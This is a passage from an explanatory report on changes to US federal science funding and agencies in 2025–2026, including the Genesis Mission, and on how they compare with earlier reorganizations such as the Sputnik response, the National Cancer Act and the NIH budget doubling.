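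The delay may not stop other agencies from acting on their own. AIBS reports that NSF's draft grant policy no longer includes the provisions based only on OMB's proposal, but that other agencies are still adopting parts of the rule. The University of Oregon's *Updates on Federal Actions Related to Research* reports that the Education Department, for example, has proposed favoring applicants who accept lower overhead and making awards easier to end. It also reports that the White House seems to have dropped a plan for a commission, led by Vought, that could veto NIH grants.

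The "gold standard science" order, which Trump signed on May 23, 2025, mostly covers how agencies conduct and use science. It calls for research that is reproducible, open about errors and uncertainty, and free of conflicts of interest, among other things. Few scientists object to these principles, but enforcement is disputed because the order has a senior appointee at each agency handle alleged violations. An appointee could use that authority to correct sloppy work or to discredit a sound finding that the administration dislikes. The order also told agencies to withdraw scientific integrity policies adopted under President Biden. It remains in force and needs no action from Congress.

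### What did Congress agree to fund?

The administration's first full budget request, for fiscal year 2026, would have cut science far more than the canceled grants did, but Congress rejected most of the cuts. Nature put the proposed cuts at 35% of federal research spending, or $32 billion, in an article quoted by beSpacific's *US science after a year of Trump*.

| Agency | Requested for 2026 | Enacted for 2026 |
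|---|---|---|
| NIH | About $27.5 billion | About $48.7 billion |
| NSF | $3.9 billion | $8.75 billion |
| NASA science | $3.9 billion | $7.25 billion |

Scientific societies campaigned against the cuts. Members of the American Physical Society sent Congress thousands of letters, according to APS News' *After a year of strong APS advocacy, Congress protects funding for science* (2026).

For fiscal year 2027 the administration again asked to cut NSF by more than half, and it also sought a 42% cut to NASA science, according to Eos. This time Congress is divided. House appropriators backed cuts of 20% to NSF and 17% to NASA science, while Senate appropriators proposed modest increases for both (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). The Senate draft would give NSF $8.8 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related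 Agencies, 2027*. The House cut would leave NSF about $7 billion. In early December neither version had become law, and NIH's budget for the year was also unsettled.

Agencies also have to award the money Congress provides, and NSF has fallen behind. By mid-April 2026, more than halfway through the fiscal year, it had made only 613 grants, about 20% of the usual number by that date, and awarded about a third of the usual amount (APS News' *NSF lags in grant awards and Trump again proposes deep cuts* (2026)). The average grant was therefore larger than usual, as would happen if NSF were paying for more grants in full at the start. But that explains only part of the gap, because the total amount awarded was also far below normal.

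In the University of California case, NSF, NIH and the other agencies also admitted that they hadn't moved money from some canceled grants into other grant programs, although Congress had provided the money for grants. The researchers argue that this violates the separation of powers. No court had ruled on that claim by September, when the judge put it on hold until the Supreme Court decided whether to take the case.

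### Staff and advisers

In 2025, 10,109 federal employees with doctorates in science, technology or health left their jobs. That was 14% of all such employees, according to figures from Science magazine quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *10,000 scientists gone* (2026). At 14 research agencies, departures outnumbered new hires by eleven to one. Some who left would have retired or moved on anyway, but agencies would normally have hired many more replacements.

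These losses affect grantmaking as well as the agencies' own research, because agencies need skilled staff to recruit reviewers, notice when a panel has misjudged an unusual proposal and check on projects under way. Several of Kratsios's reforms, such as faster grants and experiments on grantmaking, would need more of this work. Experienced program officers are also much harder to bring back than grants, which a court can order an agency to restore.

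NSF has changed more than most agencies. In May 2025 it planned to abolish all 37 of its divisions, which had organized its grants by field. It restructured again that December and loosened its requirements for reviewing grants, according to AIP's *This Week Archive*. The administration also announced plans to break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research, a Colorado laboratory that NSF funds.

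In April 2026 Trump dismissed the members of the National Science Board, the outside experts who oversee NSF. The 1950 law that created NSF still provides for a board to set its policy, so Trump can appoint new members. NSF also had no permanent director when the New Golden Age report came out in July.

Outside advisers have also lost influence elsewhere. DOE merged its six science committees into one, and the Environmental Protection Agency dismissed science advisers who have since regrouped under nonprofits. FYI lists reports from July 2026 of wider cuts to federal advisory boards that could affect NASA. Administrations normally have the power to replace advisers, but having fewer of them makes it harder to tell whether officials are following expert advice.

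The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are harder for a president to control because they are private organizations, but they advise the government, which pays for much of their work. In July 2026, around the time the Academies published an updated report on how climate change affects extreme weather, Trump threatened them with debarment, which would cut them off from federal contracts and grants. Representative Brian Babin, the Republican chair of the House science committee, said the report raised "transparency concerns," according to Eos. Kratsios agreed with him that the Academies need more federal oversight. Debarment normally requires a formal process in which the organization can respond, so a threat alone doesn't end their federal work, but it could make them more cautious about what they publish.

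### How do these changes compare with the Genesis Mission?

| Change | Scale | Who decides what to fund | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | More than $5 billion committed, over an unstated period | Officials choose the problems; experts review proposals; DOE selects projects | Under way |
| NIH terminations and freezes | $7.53 billion unspent when NIH stopped the grants | Officials, after peer review | NIH had restored about 93% by June; lawsuits continue |
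| NSF terminations | $693 million | Officials, after peer review | Courts have restored some grants |
| NIH overhead cap | More than $4 billion a year | No direct change | Courts blocked it |
| Proposed 2026 budget cuts | $32 billion | Congress | Congress mostly rejected them |
| OMB grant rule | Grants across the government | Political appointees | Congress has barred it through December 11 |

These sums measure different things, and some overlap, so they can't be added together. But NIH alone stopped grants worth about one and a half times the whole Genesis commitment, and the proposed budget cuts were more than six times as large. Much of the Genesis money may come from existing budgets. The mission is therefore probably not the biggest change to federal science since 2025, or since 1945.

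The Genesis Mission and the OMB rule would both give officials more power, but at different stages. In a Genesis competition, the government limits the topics before anyone applies, and scientists know what they are competing for. Under the rule, scientists could still propose their own questions, but an appointee could reject a proposal that reviewers had ranked first, or cancel its grant two years later. For a university biologist who depends on NIH funding, the rule would matter much more than the mission. The rule would also apply to Genesis grants, so a team could propose exactly what DOE asked for, satisfy the reviewers and still lose its funding when priorities changed.

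## How do earlier reorganizations compare?

Whether the Genesis Mission is the biggest overhaul in 80 years depends on what is measured. On most measures, the strongest candidate since Congress created NSF in 1950 is the American response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. The Genesis Mission ranks low on funding and last on legislation. It could eventually rank near the top for changing how agencies choose research, partly because earlier reorganizations did little to change that.

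### Five measures

People could mean at least five things by a big overhaul:

- Money moved: how much research spending grew or shifted, counting what agencies received rather than what officials promised.
- New law: whether Congress changed what agencies must or may do.
- New institutions: whether the government created, merged or closed agencies.
- Change in how research is chosen: who picks the questions, and how they judge proposals.
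- Durability: whether the change outlasted the officials who made it.

Funding alone is a poor test of an overhaul, because research budgets often change sharply. In a study of five agencies, Fieldhouse and Mertens counted 257 occasions between 1947 and 2019 when an agency's research funding rose by at least 5% or fell by at least 2.5% after inflation. (In the latest version of a companion paper, *A Narrative Analysis of Federal Appropriations for Research and Development*, they count 218.) Most of these changes served a particular mission, such as putting a man on the Moon or reducing deaths from cancer. DOE's Office of Science got at most 2% more in 2026, before inflation, too little to meet the 5% threshold.

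### The response to Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. Many Americans feared that the same rocket could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. President Eisenhower was calmer, because secret spy flights had shown him that Soviet missiles were less advanced than his critics thought. But he couldn't reveal the flights, and according to *Eisenhower for Our Time*, he accepted about $2 billion in extra defense spending that he considered unnecessary. He also created the post of presidential science adviser, and Kratsios now holds a later version of it.

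The government then built new institutions quickly. It set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) on February 7, 1958, according to DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise*. Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA on July 29, and the agency opened on October 1. The Army, Navy and Air Force had all been running their own space projects, according to *50 Years Ago*, a Space.com article, so NASA combined existing work as well as adding to it. By 1966 it was spending $5.9 billion a year, or 4.4% of the federal budget, the Science History Institute reports. That one year of spending equals about $60 billion in today's money, 12 times the entire Genesis commitment.

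On September 2, 1958, Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act, which authorized 5,500 graduate fellowships over four years. He had been reluctant to involve the federal government in education at all.

NSF's budget rose from $52 million in fiscal year 1958 to $138 million the next year, and reached $495 million in 1968, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). The budget had already nearly quadrupled in 1956, before Sputnik, so Sputnik doesn't explain all of the growth. The growth later stopped, and NSF's inflation-adjusted budget was slightly smaller in 1984 than in 1968.

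NASA, DARPA and the science adviser's job have all lasted. DARPA also developed its own way of choosing research, with program managers who seek out promising projects. But NSF and NIH continued to rely on investigator-initiated grants and peer review, so after Sputnik most university scientists got more money through the same postwar system.

### The National Cancer Act

The National Cancer Act, which President Nixon signed on December 23, 1971, is probably the closest precedent for the Genesis Mission. In January of that year, Nixon had called for the kind of effort that split the atom and took people to the Moon, the same two comparisons the Trump administration makes. He also worked mainly through an existing agency, the National Cancer Institute at NIH.

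The Nixon Foundation (2015) puts the approved funding at $1.5 billion, starting at $400 million in fiscal year 1972 and rising by $100 million a year through 1974. Fred Hutch's *Nixon's War on Cancer* (2016) puts it at $1.6 billion, perhaps because it includes separate money for cancer control programs. In today's prices that is more than $11 billion, over twice the Genesis commitment, although the institute would have received some of it anyway.

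Congress also gave the institute unusual independence. Its director submits a budget to the president without going through NIH or the health department, and the president appoints the director and an advisory board, according to the National Cancer Institute. Congress let the head of NIH comment on this budget but not change it. It also created a three-member panel to report to the president on the program's progress. The act funded 15 new cancer research centers, according to The Cancer Letter (2024).

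Some of this may have come at the expense of other fields. By 1974 even the President's Cancer Panel worried that the budgets of NIH's other institutes were stagnating. Scientists working outside the Genesis topics have a similar worry about funding at DOE.

Ten years after the act, critics were calling it a failure, and in 2016 cancer was still the second leading cause of death in the United States. Fred Hutch argues that the act nevertheless set a course for cancer research that was still producing results decades later. The act did very well on durability, since the panel and the special budget both lasted at least 50 years, but nobody found the cure Nixon wanted.

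### From the Atomic Energy Commission to DOE

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, which many people saw as a conflict of interest. In 1974 Congress abolished it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over the laboratories and the weapons work. Congress later merged the Energy Research and Development Administration with several other agencies to form DOE, which opened on October 1, 1977, with a budget of about $10 billion.

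Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute both new agencies to the oil shocks of the 1970s, which also led to large increases in energy research funding. Much of that funding disappeared in the 1980s, when oil became cheaper and the Reagan administration cut energy programs, but the institutions have lasted much longer.

This was probably the largest reorganization of civilian science since 1950, measured by how many institutions the government closed, split and merged. The national laboratories changed parent agencies twice in three years and took on more work outside nuclear energy. But contractors continued to run most of them, as they still do under the Genesis Mission.

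### A rule without money, and money without a rule

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let universities, nonprofits and small businesses keep the rights to inventions they made with federal funding, but it didn't move any research money. Before then, agencies had different patent policies, and the government often kept those rights. Universities went from a few hundred patents a year around 1980 to several thousand a year by the 2010s, and many opened offices to license them to companies.

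The Science Coalition, a group of research universities, says people credit the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 with helping to create the biotechnology industry. The coalition's members benefit from the law, so its claim calls for caution. University patenting was also already rising in the 1970s, and the pioneering biotechnology company Genentech started in 1976, four years before the act passed. But the act is still in force after almost 46 years, and it changed what happens to discoveries at nearly every research university. It had much less effect on how agencies choose what to fund.

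When Congress doubled NIH's budget, by contrast, NIH spent the money in much the same way as before. Congress raised the budget through ordinary appropriations from $13.7 billion in fiscal year 1998 to $27.2 billion in 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026). Over those five years, NIH received about $36 billion more than it would have at the 1998 level. That is about $55 billion in 2024 prices, or 11 times the Genesis commitment.

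Universities had expanded because they expected growth to continue, but it stopped. The Association for Psychological Science's *NIH in the Budget Doldrums* describes the result as eroded purchasing power and "many unfulfilled expectations". By 2015 NIH's budget bought 22% less research than at its peak, and in 2026 it still bought 10% less. Even so, NIH has kept about three-quarters of what it gained between 1998 and 2003, after inflation.

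### The CHIPS and Science Act

The CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed on August 9, 2022, appropriated about $53 billion, mostly to bring semiconductor manufacturing to the United States. For the science agencies, it mainly authorized money, meaning it set amounts that later appropriations bills could provide. The National Science Foundation says its guaranteed share was only $200 million over five years.

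The later bills fell far short of the plan for NSF.

| Fiscal year | Authorized for NSF | Appropriated | Share provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $11.90 billion | $9.88 billion | 83% |
| 2024 | $15.65 billion | $9.06 billion | 58% |
| 2025 | $16.71 billion | $9.06 billion | 54% |
| 2026 | $17.83 billion | $8.75 billion | 49% |
| Total | $62.08 billion | $36.75 billion | 59% |

The 2023 figure includes emergency money, and Trump later canceled $234 million of the 2025 amount. The total gap of about $25 billion is five times the Genesis commitment.

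Other programs also received less than Congress had authorized. The Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Gaps Continues to Stifle Scientific Competitiveness* found that Tech Hubs, a program for regional technology centers, had received only 5% of its authorized $10 billion by 2024. Earlier, in 2002, Congress had authorized $9.8 billion for NSF in 2007, but NSF received $5.9 billion.

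The act gave a legal basis to a new NSF directorate for technology and partnerships, which supports work closer to practical use than most of NSF's grants. The administration tried to cut the directorate's budget by 43% in 2026, so it's too early to say how well it will last. Congress can leave an authorization unfunded, and the White House's $5 billion commitment to Genesis has even less legal backing than an authorization.

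### The ranking on each measure

The ratings below are judgments, and some could reasonably be a step higher or lower.

| Change | Money moved | New law | New institutions | How research is chosen | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik response, 1957–58 | High | High | High | Medium: new methods at ARPA | High |
| National Cancer Act, 1971 | Medium | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Atomic Energy Commission to DOE, 1974–77 | Medium | High | High | Low | High for institutions, low for money |
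| Bayh-Dole Act, 1980 | None | High | Low | Low | High |
| NIH doubling, 1998–2003 | High | Low | None | None | Medium |
| CHIPS and Science Act, 2022 | High for factories, low for research | High | Medium | Low | Cannot yet be scored |
| Genesis Mission, 2025 | Low so far; much of the $5 billion is unexplained | None | Low: a platform and a consortium | Medium at DOE; elsewhere cannot yet be scored | Cannot yet be scored |
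| New Golden Age report, 2026 | None so far | None | Cannot yet be scored | Cannot yet be scored | Cannot yet be scored |

The Sputnik response and the NIH doubling rank first in money, well ahead of the full $5 billion Genesis commitment even if all of it were new. GovConWire gives a little more detail on the commitment's makeup than the White House announcement does, listing about $560 million from NSF. This includes $380 million for 20 automated laboratory sites with the Astera Institute, a private research funder that may be paying part of the cost. NSF, the Defense Department, DOE and NASA together account for about $2.4 billion, which leaves a little over half of the total unexplained.

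Neither the Genesis Mission nor the report has changed any law, so they tie for last on that measure. Even the NIH doubling required Congress to vote for more money each year. The creation of NASA and DOE was a far larger institutional change than a shared computing platform, although NSF's automated laboratories could narrow the gap slightly if they open.

The Sputnik response compares well with the Genesis Mission even at one year, before its institutions had decades to grow. By October 4, 1958, a year after Sputnik's launch, the government had opened two agencies, Congress had passed two major laws, and NSF's budget had more than doubled. A year after Trump's order, the Genesis Mission had nearly 300 projects and an early version of its platform, but no law of its own.

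Still, early results can be a poor guide to whether a reorganization will last. ARPA lost most of its space work to NASA and the military services within about two years of its founding. An observer in 1960 might have doubted that it had much of a future, but it went on to fund the computer network that led to the internet.

### The best case for Genesis

The case for ranking the Genesis Mission high rests on how agencies choose and carry out research, which none of the six earlier changes altered much at NIH and NSF. To rank first, Genesis wouldn't need a budget the size of Apollo's, but those two agencies would have to direct a large share of their grants toward problems the government has picked, or make AI a normal requirement for funding.

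The Genesis Mission is also unusually broad. NASA focused on space, the National Cancer Act on one group of diseases, and ARPA on the military, while the White House expects more than 15 agencies to use the Genesis platform. If most federally funded scientists came to depend on the platform, the mission could affect more of them than any of those programs did. The Bayh-Dole Act shows that a change can spread this widely without a large appropriation.

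The New Golden Age report strengthens the case. The Sputnik response was also a collection of separate decisions, so it seems fair to count the mission and the report together. The report's long grants, golden tickets and experiments on grantmaking would reach scientists who never use the platform. Together, the mission and the report could change both which subjects agencies fund and how they judge proposals, which no administration has done across the government since 1950.

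So far, the clearest changes are at DOE, where officials already directed much of the research, while NSF has mostly added to its old system. Ranking Genesis as the biggest overhaul therefore means giving more weight to how research is chosen than to money or law, and assuming that NIH and NSF will change much more than they have.
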